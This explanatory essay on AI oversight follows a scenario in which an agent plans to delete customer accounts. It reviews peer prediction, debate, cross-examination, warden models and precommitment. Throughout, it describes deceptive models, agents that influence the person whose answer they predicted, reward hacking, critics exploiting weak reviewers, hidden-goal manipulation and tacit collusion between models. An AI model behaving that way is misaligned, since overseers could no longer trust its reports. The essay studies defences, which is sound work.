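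The model correctly predicted the outcome of 75.0% of 68 cases, while the experts were right in 59.1% of their 171 predictions. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap (p = 0.025). When the researchers used the experts' majority view on each case as a single prediction, the model still led, but its lead was no longer statistically significant. The experts did slightly better at predicting the votes of individual justices, at 67.9% to 66.7%. Much of the model's advantage on case outcomes came from Justice O'Connor, who was pivotal and whose votes the experts predicted especially badly.

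The experts could have explained their forecasts far better than the model could. A reviewer who chose between them based on their explanations would probably have picked the experts, whose forecasts were less accurate.

The model predicted well without taking account of the statutes, the precedents or the Court's own explanations, so its accuracy was no evidence that it understood the law. The manager's agent could similarly do well by predicting whatever she usually says, even if the reasons it gives for each reading are wrong.

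That kind of prediction fails when an unusual case looks like a usual one. *Grutter* and *Gratz*, two cases that term about affirmative action in university admissions, had the same values on all six of the model's variables, so the model predicted that O'Connor would vote the same way in both, but she didn't. The experts did better than the model on narrow questions of procedure, which probably depended on details the six variables left out. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, all three experts correctly predicted that the Court would unanimously uphold the lower court, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

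### Peer prediction, when no answer will come

Some readings are never settled, because the manager may leave the company or the principal may be a committee. *Peer prediction* is meant to score answers in such cases by how well they predict one another. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts it from economics to language models.

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, which may be much weaker, acts as the "expert". Scoring then works as follows:

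1. The expert estimates how likely one participant, the target, is to give the answer it gave, A_t.
2. The expert reads the answer of another participant, the source, A_s, and estimates the probability of A_t again.
3. The source receives log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t), the change in the logarithm of that probability.
4. The procedure repeats for other pairs of participants and adds up each one's scores as a source.

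Suppose the expert initially gives a probability of 0.5 that another model will read the manager's instruction as "archive", and the model does read it that way. If the source's answer raises the expert's probability to 0.8, the source scores log(0.8 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.47, using natural logarithms. If the answer lowers it to 0.2, the source scores about −0.92. An answer that gives the expert no information about other models' readings scores zero.

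The idea is that honest, well-informed answers reflect something the participants share, such as the solution to a problem. Qiu and colleagues point out that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often also guess where others will go wrong. The expert's own probabilities receive a logarithmic score, which is another proper scoring rule, so the expert too has a reason to report honestly.

Their first theorem is that honest answers from everyone form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning no participant can expect a higher score by changing its behaviour alone. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The theorem doesn't rule out collusion, in which several participants change their answers together.

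It also assumes a *shared prior*, meaning that all participants and experts agree, before seeing any answers, on how likely each combination of answers is. Qiu and colleagues call this unrealistic, since developers may train different models on different data. Their second theorem relaxes the assumption if participants and experts are numerous and their priors come from the same population. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount ε by deviating.

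The number needed may be large. The theorem asks for at least

16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

participants, and as many experts. I₀ limits how strongly one answer can predict another, L₀ limits how far the priors can differ, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1, four possible answers and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 1,470 of each. That many is sufficient but may not be necessary, and Qiu and colleagues' training experiment used four participants and one expert.

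### How peer prediction did against deceptive models

To test resistance to deception, Qiu and colleagues instructed some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to answer deceptively. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. Small expert models, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size), scored the answers by peer prediction. For comparison, small models also rated the answers directly, as ordinary judges.

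When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's ratings were worse than guessing at separating honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it resisted deception better as the gap widened. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends more on the answer it is shown because it can't solve the problem alone, so a misleading answer damages its prediction more and lowers the deceiver's score more. They found a similar trend with a model that Wen and colleagues had trained on human approval.

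In another experiment, they trained a model on deceptive answers and then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the model's lost accuracy, even with the smallest expert.

These results are promising, but they are averages over many questions. When Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive copies one question at a time, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models they paired. A company might use average scores to choose between two agents, but a single score couldn't justify approving a particular deletion.

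The results also depend on how many participants are deceptive and how large the expert is. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. Honest answers did better with a much smaller expert, though the results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

### From known answers to intent

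The researchers could check the answer to every question in these experiments, but what a manager meant by "inactive" can't be checked in the same way. The theorem still applies, because it concerns whether participants report what they think, whatever the subject. If its assumptions hold, each model has a reason to report honestly what it thinks she meant, though it may still have misunderstood her.

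On questions with known answers, honesty was linked to correctness because many honest models had found the right solution and so tended to agree. The strength of that link varied by subject. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues note that the method works better for reasoning than for knowledge. Reading the manager's instruction depends heavily on facts about her and her company, so it probably belongs with the subjects where the method works poorly.

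In the benchmark from *The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026), language models write analogies and grade each other's work. Nordfors gives more weight to judges whose grades agree with the others', but only for factual accuracy, where he assumes that competent judges agree because they recognize the same truth. He writes that on matters of taste "agreement is shared convention", so rewarding it would reward conformity.

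The models' agreement about "clear out" could likewise reflect a convention. If most English speakers use the phrase for getting rid of things, many models will choose deletion, and their answers will predict one another well. That would be relevant evidence of the phrase's ordinary meaning, but much weaker evidence of what this manager meant, since she used it for archiving in five of her eight tickets. The models may also agree because they share a mistake.

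Agreement would be more informative if the participants worked from different records, with one seeing only the manager's emails, another only the ticket history and a third only the database.

The method can also be tested. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers. The colleague could collect old instructions that the manager later clarified, and check whether the higher-scoring readings were the ones she had intended. If they were, that would be a reason to use the method on instructions she can't explain. The evidence would still be incomplete, because the instructions she clarified may have been the easier ones.

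### Ways to build a misleading record

An agent that chooses what to predict can build a good record from easy questions. It might predict that the manager will want the company to pass the audit and current customers to keep their accounts. A question is probably too easy if every rival reading leads to the same prediction. The colleague should choose the questions or draw them at random from all the instructions the agent handles, and score a refusal to predict as a forecast of 0.5.

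Comparing the agent's score with a simple baseline also helps. If the manager chooses deletion 70% of the time, a forecaster who always gives deletion a probability of 0.7 gets an average Brier score of 0.21 without reading the instructions. The agent deserves credit only for scoring lower than 0.21.

A vague prediction is hard to prove wrong. "She will confirm that she wanted the old accounts dealt with" will come true whether she meant deletion, archiving or something in between. The colleague can require the AI to choose from fixed options, and set a deadline for her answer and a rule for scoring mixed answers such as "archive most of them and delete the spam". Ruger and colleagues classed every court decision as "affirm" or "reverse" and counted partial reversals as "reverse". This made scoring simple but ignored the legal reasoning that lawyers care about.

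A more serious problem is that an agent can earn a good record on routine work and then rely on it for an important decision. Suppose it has correctly predicted the manager's answer in 190 of 200 cases about calendar entries and draft emails. That 95% record is little evidence that it has read the deletion instruction correctly. In routine cases the words, the manager's habits and her wishes usually all support the same answer, so the record can mislead even if the agent isn't scheming. An agent that behaves differently when the stakes are high would have the same record until a high-stakes case arose.

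The colleague should therefore keep a separate record for each kind of decision, which makes the shortage of cases worse. If irreversible instructions arrive once a month, collecting 33 of them takes almost three years, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then. Invented and old instructions can supply some of the missing cases, provided the agent can't tell them from live work. For rare and serious decisions, though, there may never be enough cases of the right kind.

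### Keeping the answer independent of the argument

An agent can also improve its score by influencing the person whose answer it has predicted. Suppose a manager would answer "delete" with probability 0.4 if the agent didn't talk to her first. The agent has forecast 0.9, so its expected Brier score is 0.49. If it does talk to her, and persuades her in half the cases where she would have answered differently, the probability rises to 0.7 and the expected score falls to 0.25. The lower score makes the agent look like a much better forecaster, although it understands her no better than before.

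This is a *self-fulfilling prediction*, and a proper scoring rule doesn't prevent it. Even an honest forecaster expects a penalty of q(1 − q), which shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain, so an agent that can influence the manager has an incentive to make her answer predictable. The rule guarantees honesty only when the forecaster can't affect the outcome.

An AI could realistically persuade people in this way. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people chose the wrong answer almost half the time when Claude argued for it. An agent can also persuade without trying to, for instance by sending the manager a note that it has "cleared the stale accounts as requested" before anyone asks what she wanted.

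For this reason, the answer has to come from someone who hasn't heard the agent's argument. If the manager reads the defence first, her answer partly measures how persuasive it was, which is what the prediction was supposed to avoid measuring. The colleague can protect the answer fairly cheaply:

1. The agent gives its forecast to the colleague, and the manager doesn't see it.
2. Someone who hasn't read the defence writes the question. It describes each rival reading in equal detail and lists them in random order.
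3. The manager answers before she sees the defence or learns what the agent has done.
4. The colleague checks the message logs for any contact between the agent and the manager about the accounts.

The colleague has read the defence and may have found it convincing, so it's safer for somebody else to write the question. Surveys should also use people who know nothing about the dispute. Such precautions are harder to apply to rulings, because an authority normally hears arguments before deciding, though a court hears both sides. If the company's data protection officer rules after reading only the agent's memorandum, her ruling is poor evidence that the agent was right.

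Isolating the manager is a problem when the standard is what she would endorse on reflection, because somebody has to tell her the relevant facts, such as the auditors' planned inspection. The colleague could ask her twice, once before she learns anything new and again after she has read the audit plan itself, without the agent's summary. Her first answer would resolve a prediction about what she meant, and her second would resolve a prediction about what she would endorse.

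### Why predictions come too late for the deletion

If the manager answers on Monday, her answer will improve or damage the agent's record, but the accounts will already be gone. If she can answer before Friday, the colleague should follow her answer and doesn't need the prediction. Either way, predicting her answer doesn't settle whether to delete the accounts.

Past predictions can still help if there are enough of them. Suppose the agent gives its reading a 90% probability, but similar forecasts in its records came true only 70% of the time. The colleague should then use 70%, which is below the 80% the company requires before an irreversible deletion. Forecasts can also help decide which instructions to bring to a busy manager. If the agent and a rival model both give 95% to the same harmless reading, the colleague can probably let the agent go ahead without asking the manager, whose time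 is better spent on cases where the two disagree.

The colleague can look for a reversible step that leaves time to settle the question, such as archiving the accounts by Friday. If the manager later confirms that she wanted them all deleted, the agent can delete them, and if she meant only the closed accounts, it can restore the rest.

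## Cross-examination by a second model

The colleague can't score the agent's forecast until the manager is back, but a second model can cross-examine the agent before Friday. Unlike the colleague, the second model can search the company's files about as fast as the agent can. The colleague then decides whether the second model's objections are valid.

### A word that changes its meaning

Suppose the colleague asks why the company can do without the records, and the agent adds two steps to its defence:

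- Step 1: The 2,000 accounts on the list are inactive, because nobody has logged in to them for twelve months.
- Step 2: Deleting inactive accounts is safe, because those customers have ended their subscriptions.

Both steps sound right. But step 1 uses "inactive" as the data policy does, for accounts that nobody uses, while step 2 is true only of accounts with the database status "inactive", which customers have closed. Some customers keep paying for a subscription they never open. The cross-examiner can bring this out as follows:

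1. The agent writes its argument in numbered steps and can't change them afterwards.
2. The cross-examiner picks a claim that the conclusion depends on and that looks weak, here the claim that inactive customers have ended their subscriptions.
3. It pins down the definition with a borderline case: "Is an account inactive if the customer hasn't logged in for fourteen months but still pays every month?"
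4. It puts this question to two separate copies of the agent. One copy has only step 1 in front of it and the other only step 2, and neither sees the other's answer.
5. It finds an account on the list with a payment last month and gives the colleague the account number.

If one copy answers yes and the other no, the agent has contradicted itself. If both answer yes, step 2 is false, because this customer hasn't ended the subscription. If both answer no, step 1 is false, because the list contains an account that isn't inactive by the agent's own definition. The argument fails in all three cases if the account exists, which the colleague can confirm by opening one payment record.

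The deletion reading could still be right, since the manager may have meant every unused account, including those of paying customers. But the colleague now knows that the agent has been using "inactive" in two senses.

Separate copies are useful because an agent answering every question in one conversation can see where the questions are leading and adjust its definition. Some contradictions between copies mean little, though, because a model can answer a hard borderline question differently by chance. If two copies of an honest agent disagreed on 10% of such questions, ten questions would produce at least one contradiction about 65% of the time. The cross-examiner should therefore repeat the question in fresh sessions and show which step the contradiction breaks.

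An agent could also try to stay consistent by answering "yes" to everything or by saying "it depends." The cross-examiner can check for automatic yeses by reversing the wording for one copy ("Is this account still active?"). If the agent won't choose a definition, the colleague can treat the step as unsupported.

### From debate to cross-examination

Cross-examination of AI systems grew out of *debate*, a training method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a person judges which gave the most true, useful information. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

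Part of the case for debate is mathematical. A reviewer with limited time who judges answers directly can handle only problems in the class NP, where a right answer comes with a proof short enough to check. According to *AI safety via debate*, the same reviewer can settle any problem in PSPACE by listening to two debaters who play perfectly. Computer scientists believe PSPACE, which includes working out who wins certain board games, is much larger than NP.

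Debate can help a reviewer judge work they couldn't fully check alone, because the debaters focus on the point they disagree about. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that writes a large change to a company's software. Its opponent objects that one function returns a wrong value. The model traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes a single call to a software library, and the model cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The reviewer can settle the dispute by looking up the version, without understanding the whole change.

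A related paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), calculates how little a reviewer needs to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to one step as wrong, and the reviewer checks only that step. If every step combines two earlier yes-or-no values, a computation with s steps requires the reviewer to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

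yes-or-no values. The logarithm covers the number of the disputed step, and the other three are the step's result and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, that comes to 23. But the proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability, so the opponent always finds an error if there is one. Each step must also follow a fixed rule, and no such rule leads from "clear out" to "delete".

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tried the method on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements early on and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano's remedy, cross-examination, saves a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. A dishonest debater must then either settle the details in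 advance, which gives the opponent something definite to attack, or risk contradicting itself. In theory, this extends debate to problems whose proofs are far too long for anyone to read, though again only with debaters of unlimited ability.

They also found that a debater could mislead with claims that were all true, so they let the opponent dispute whether the claims support the answer. The agent's three tickets are an example of true but misleading evidence, and a cross-examiner could respond by producing the five tickets the agent left out.

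### Flaws that nobody can locate

Real debaters miss some errors. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument that both sides know is wrong, though neither can locate the mistake. They call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater nevertheless argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and therefore none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one. Anyone who could always tell which was false could find a factor by trying different values of X.

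Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a reviewer, who could learn that factoring is hard. But they believed similar arguments were possible for all the physics questions they had been studying, and they saw no reliable way to tell them from honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Two of theirs reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the reviewer often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to decide correctly. If an argument has 100 steps and each is independently 99% likely to be right, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are right.

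The agent's defence could have the same problem. Suppose the agent claims that nothing in 40,000 company emails requires keeping the accounts, and supports this with 400 summaries of 100 emails each. The cross-examiner has reason to doubt the claim, because a company lawyer recently mentioned that she had asked someone to preserve customer records. But no search finds her request, so the cross-examiner can object only that one of the 400 summaries is probably wrong. It could make the same objection to an honest argument. If only one summary is wrong, checking 59 at random would find it only about 15% of the time.

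A vague objection like this is useful only if the reviewer knows how often the cross-examiner raises it when nothing is wrong. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a reviewer can trust an argument only when random checks would find its flaws. The argument must be either small or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and a colleague first released in June 2025, removes the need to locate the flaw in an argument. One model, the *prover*, argues for an answer, and another, the *estimator*, only has to express reasonable uncertainty about the parts of the argument.

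1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states how likely it is to be true.
2. The prover splits its case into sub-claims. The estimator gives a probability for each and for every combination of them.
3. The prover picks a sub-claim whose probability it considers wrong, states whether it is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim in turn.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the reviewer judges the last sub-claim directly.

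The prover gains points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and the estimator loses the same number of points. In the final round, an error is a difference from the reviewer's judgement. In earlier rounds, it is a mismatch between a claim's probability and the probability implied by those of its sub-claims.

To see how this helps, suppose the agent's case rests on five sub-claims. Both models know that one of them is false, but neither knows which. The estimator gives each an 80% probability of being true and gives all five together no chance, so the case fails. The prover can pick one sub-claim and object that 80% is too low. If that sub-claim is true, the prover gains 0.2, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.8. Since it has to pick blindly, it expects to gain

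0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

The full protocol also scales the points by round. The older rules required the opponent to find the false sub-claim to win, whereas this protocol requires the prover to show that the estimates are wrong, which it can't do if it can't locate the flaw in its own argument.

This would also defeat some correct arguments, so the method works fully only for arguments that are *stable*. Suppose each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, however the errors are related. The argument is *ρ-stable* if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε. When ρ is small, small doubts about the sub-claims lead to only a small doubt about the conclusion.

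Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. Overturning that majority takes flaws in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If those flaws fall at random among the favourable studies, each of these has a 1 in 4 chance of being flawed, but the conclusion is certain to change. ρ is therefore 1 ÷ ¼ = 4, however many studies there are. If an argument instead needs every one of its sub-claims, ρ equals the number of sub-claims. With 50 sub-claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be wrong half the time.

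The earlier preprint defined stability by the probability of one sub-claim given others, which led to an error in its main theorem. The revision, released a year later in July 2026, uses each sub-claim's overall probability instead. It adds three authors, who found and fixed the error.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The *completeness* result concerns honest provers. If the prover knows the answer to every sub-claim that comes up and can split its case in a stable way, then on nearly all questions its expected payoff is at least

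1 ÷ ρ^(d+1)

where d is the number of levels at which it splits the case. This holds whatever the estimator does. The payoff can be small, at 1/64 for ρ = 4 and two levels, so training may take many debates to pick up the signal.

The *soundness* result concerns all provers, including dishonest ones. For any prover, there is an estimator with somewhat more computing power that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

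P(prover's answer is right) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small margin. A prover that answers 60% of questions correctly therefore averages at most 60% of the honest minimum, plus η. This doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest prover can't escape it with a fragile or obfuscated argument. If the honest prover can find only an unstable argument, however, it may lose even when both models know that it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of that kind.

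Both results are about incentives over many questions and don't guarantee a correct verdict on any one of them. They also assume that the reviewer judges the last sub-claim correctly. The soundness proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find the estimator another way. The theorem also allows the estimator computing power that grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each split. That factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and over a billion for ten.

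Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect legal arguments to be fairly stable because they combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. It seems doubtful that this applies to instructions, because one document often settles what an instruction means. If the manager wrote on Monday that the team should keep all customer records until after the audit, ten signs that she usually means "delete" wouldn't outweigh that message. In such a case, the colleague would do better to have both models search for the decisive message than estimate probabilities.

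### When one critique helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simple form of debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it, and a critic (a second instance of the same model) agreed or disagreed. A weaker model, the reviewer, decided whether the answer was correct. The paper compared this with *consultancy*, in which the first model defends its answer without a critic.

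The researchers scored reviewers by macro-F1, which averages how well they identify right and wrong answers, so a reviewer that approves everything scores badly. The table shows how many points the critic added, and how often the reviewer worked through the answer for itself when it reached a correct verdict.

| Stronger model and reviewer | Task | Gain over consultancy | Reviewer checked, consultancy | Reviewer checked, debate |
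|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those pairings, the critic was better than the lone reviewer at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the reviewer treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the reviewer, and the reviewer summarised the objections as evidence instead of verifying them. Since the two conditions were either both present or both absent in all five pairings, the results can't show which matters more.

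The critic helped mostly by keeping reviewers from approving wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the rate of such approvals fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the rate at which reviewers rejected right answers hardly changed. Reviewers scored within three points of the critic, so a critic probably can't make a reviewer much better than itself.

Almost all of the improvement came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, reviewers who saw only the opening statements agreed 94–99% of the time with those who saw the full debate. The researchers tried adding a second consultant on programming problems, but it didn't close the gap. The manager's colleague can therefore start with a single independent critique, which takes far less time to read than a long exchange.

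### Human reviewers and model reviewers

The colleague is a person and may use a debate differently from a model. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements across five conditions, on questions about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only explored the idea.

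Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two instances of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

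That supports debate, but the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was only about nine points above the consultancy group's, and it was still wrong more than 40% of the time. More confident people were somewhat more likely to be right. In a larger pool that also included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% among the 28% who were most confident. Combining several people's votes also helped, raising accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, but letting them discuss the question first added nothing.

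For model reviewers, the results were mixed. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no starting belief.

| Reviewer | Before debate | After debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

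When Carro and colleagues instructed the models to start from a true belief in half the cases and a false one in the other half, two of the larger models improved significantly. GPT-4o rose from 53.8% to 60.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%.

Elasky and colleagues found large gains with some model reviewers, and much of the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from the tasks. A reviewer can check a good objection by testing a program on an input or comparing a puzzle's rule with its examples. But a reviewer who knows little about supersonic aviation can't work out its history from a transcript and has to decide whom to believe.

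The roles also differed, since Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with a correct answer, while Carro and colleagues always made one debater defend the false statement. Elasky and colleagues caution that their test of whether the critic outperforms the reviewer doesn't transfer cleanly to debates with assigned sides. The idea behind the test still fits some of the results. People who started at 41% had a lot to learn from a well-informed debater, while most of the models were already right at least 85% of the time. The idea doesn't explain why Gemma got so much worse.

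The colleague's job includes both kinds of question. Whether a customer on the list is still paying is like the programming problems, because the colleague can check an objection against a record. What the manager meant by "inactive" is more like the questions Carro and colleagues asked, unless she has left messages that show what she meant. Cross-examination should therefore help more with the first question than with the second.

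A cross-examiner can also help by finding evidence. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, debate worked best when the debaters could quote a passage the reviewer hadn't seen, and that its advantage shrank when the reviewer could read the passage too. The colleague hasn't read most of the company's files, so a second model that searches them could be useful even if its arguments are no better than the agent's.

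### Warnings during a conversation

A second model can help even if it never questions the first. In Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues' *LLM Wardens* (2026), 120 people made decisions with the help of an AI system that sometimes had a hidden goal, such as getting them to choose the weaker job candidate. For half of them, a less capable model, the *warden*, watched the conversation and privately warned the person when it detected manipulation. It couldn't block anything or speak to the other system.

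The manipulative system got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the four scenarios, but only 19 points in the hiring scenario, where it wasn't statistically significant. Across 16,212 simulated conversations between models, capable manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one. Wardens much weaker than the manipulator still reduced its success by about 21 points on average.

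The wardens also reduced the success of systems without a hidden goal by 8.6 points. In the hiring scenario, the warden too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. Not all of this caution was harmful. When a coding assistant asked for justified access to a folder, people with a warden tended to offer something narrower, such as uploading particular files. The manager's colleague could likewise respond to a warning by letting the agent archive the accounts but not delete them.

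### Training models against each other

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested it on mathematics problems. One model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker model with fixed abilities acted as the reviewer. If six of the reviewer's eight votes accepted a solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained the model to win the reviewer's approval without a critic.

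Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to exploit the reviewer's mistakes. With a critic, the reviewer stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between those two. Keeping this small gain as training continues matters more than its size, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

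Extra rounds also seem more useful here than they were for Elasky and colleagues, who tested models without training them. The model learned to exploit a still weaker reviewer sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

### Two persuaders and too many objections

A cross-examiner can also be persuasive and wrong, which leaves the colleague to judge two persuasive arguments. Suppose it raises a convincing objection to 90% of wrong readings and 60% of right ones. Out of 1,000 readings, 300 of them wrong, it would object convincingly to 270 wrong ones and 420 right ones. A convincing objection would therefore raise the chance that a reading is wrong only from 30% to 39%.

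Now suppose the colleague counts an objection only if it names a record that the colleague can open and that confirms it. If 70% of wrong readings and 5% of right ones draw such an objection, that makes 210 wrong readings and 35 right ones, so the chance that a reading with a confirmed objection is wrong rises to 86%. These rates are invented, but they show why a reviewer who only weighs one argument against another loses much of the benefit of a second opinion. The gpt-oss reviewer did roughly this, checking answers much less often after a critic had commented.

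A critic can also win by writing more. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the reviewer favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but also kept the critic from making more detailed points that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues also mention a concurrent study in which accuracy rose but the critic exploited the reviewer with spurious objections.

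The colleague can ask for the most damaging objection, in 150 words or less, along with the record that supports it. A company that scores its cross-examiners could also borrow a rule that Barnes and Christiano wrote to stop debates from going on forever, in which a debater gives up a small part of its score to pursue another point.

A debater's choice of what to mention remains a problem even when every statement is accurate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even honest debates with correct verdicts leave debaters some freedom to steer what the reviewer learns.

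### Errors that both models share

A cross-examiner is much less useful if it misreads the same instructions as the agent. The agent misreads 30% of its instructions. If the cross-examiner misses half of those errors, 15% of all readings are wrong and go unchallenged. If it shares most of the agent's assumptions and misses 90% of the errors, the figure rises to 27%. The colleague might still feel reassured because a second model has examined every reading.

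The critics in the study by Elasky and colleagues tended to approve wrong answers more often than they objected to right ones. Carro and colleagues provide some evidence that using different models helps, though they measured this in panels of reviewers that discussed a debate before deciding. When all seven members were the same model, accuracy went from 50.9% before discussion to 48.1% after, a difference that could be chance. When the members were drawn from five models and given different personas, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion.

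In panels of seven, members in the minority were also more likely to keep a right answer and correct a wrong one when the panel mixed models. In same-model panels, they gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and corrected wrong ones 8.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% and 27.8% in mixed panels. Panels of three showed a similar pattern, but the difference between same-model and mixed panels could have been chance. These results don't directly measure how often an interpreter and a cross-examiner make the same mistake, and mixed panels may do better partly because some of their members are stronger.

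A company can measure shared errors itself, using old instructions that the manager later clarified. Suppose the agent misreads 30 out of 100 and the cross-examiner, working alone, misreads 20. If their errors were independent, they would misread about six of the same instructions. If they misread 18 of the same instructions, the cross-examiner shares nearly all of its errors with the agent, and the company should look for a different cross-examiner. A model from another developer is a reasonable first choice, but it may have learned from much of the same text, so the company should still measure how many errors it shares with the agent.

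If the cross-examiner receives only the agent's summary of the ticket history, even a very different model will probably miss the five archive tickets. The cross-examiner should search the ticket system itself and write down its own reading of the instruction before it sees the agent's.

### Tacit agreement

Two models can also fail to oppose each other without communicating secretly. A cross-examiner might raise a few harmless objections, accept the agent's replies, and endorse the reading. From the outside, this looks just like a fair examination of a correct reading. It might happen because developers trained both models to be agreeable, or because both benefit when the colleague approves.

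The scoring rule can remove the second reason. Kenton and colleagues gave the critic whatever share of the votes the solver didn't get, so the two couldn't both gain by agreeing. Their solver and critic were the same model with different prompts, but the critic still kept the reviewer reliable. In Elasky and colleagues' format, both sides can win if the critic agrees. The critic therefore doesn't have to attack correct answers, but there is less protection against a critic that agrees too easily.

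Opposed rewards also have a drawback, since a critic rewarded only for rejections has an incentive to attack every reading, including the right ones. And they affect only what the models learn to do for the score. If both models favoured the same wrong outcome for another reason, such as a shared tendency to finish tasks quickly, opposed rewards might not be enough to make them disagree.

The company can test for this by planting readings it knows are wrong among the live ones and counting how many the cross-examiner catches. A cross-examiner that catches only 80% of planted errors would catch 14 in a row about 4% of the time, so a perfect run of 14 is fairly good evidence that the true rate is above 80%. The planted readings should resemble real mistakes, such as treating unused accounts as closed ones, and neither model should be able to tell them from ordinary work. The company should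 also plant some correct readings, because a cross-examiner that objects to everything would catch every planted error.

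## Criteria fixed before the argument is heard

Even if a cross-examiner catches every planted error, the colleague still has to decide which objections are serious enough to block the deletion. A colleague who decides this after reading the agent's reply is open to persuasion again. With precommitment, the colleague sets the test before seeing the agent's reading or its defence. The agent can then argue that its reading passes, but not that the colleague should have used a different test.

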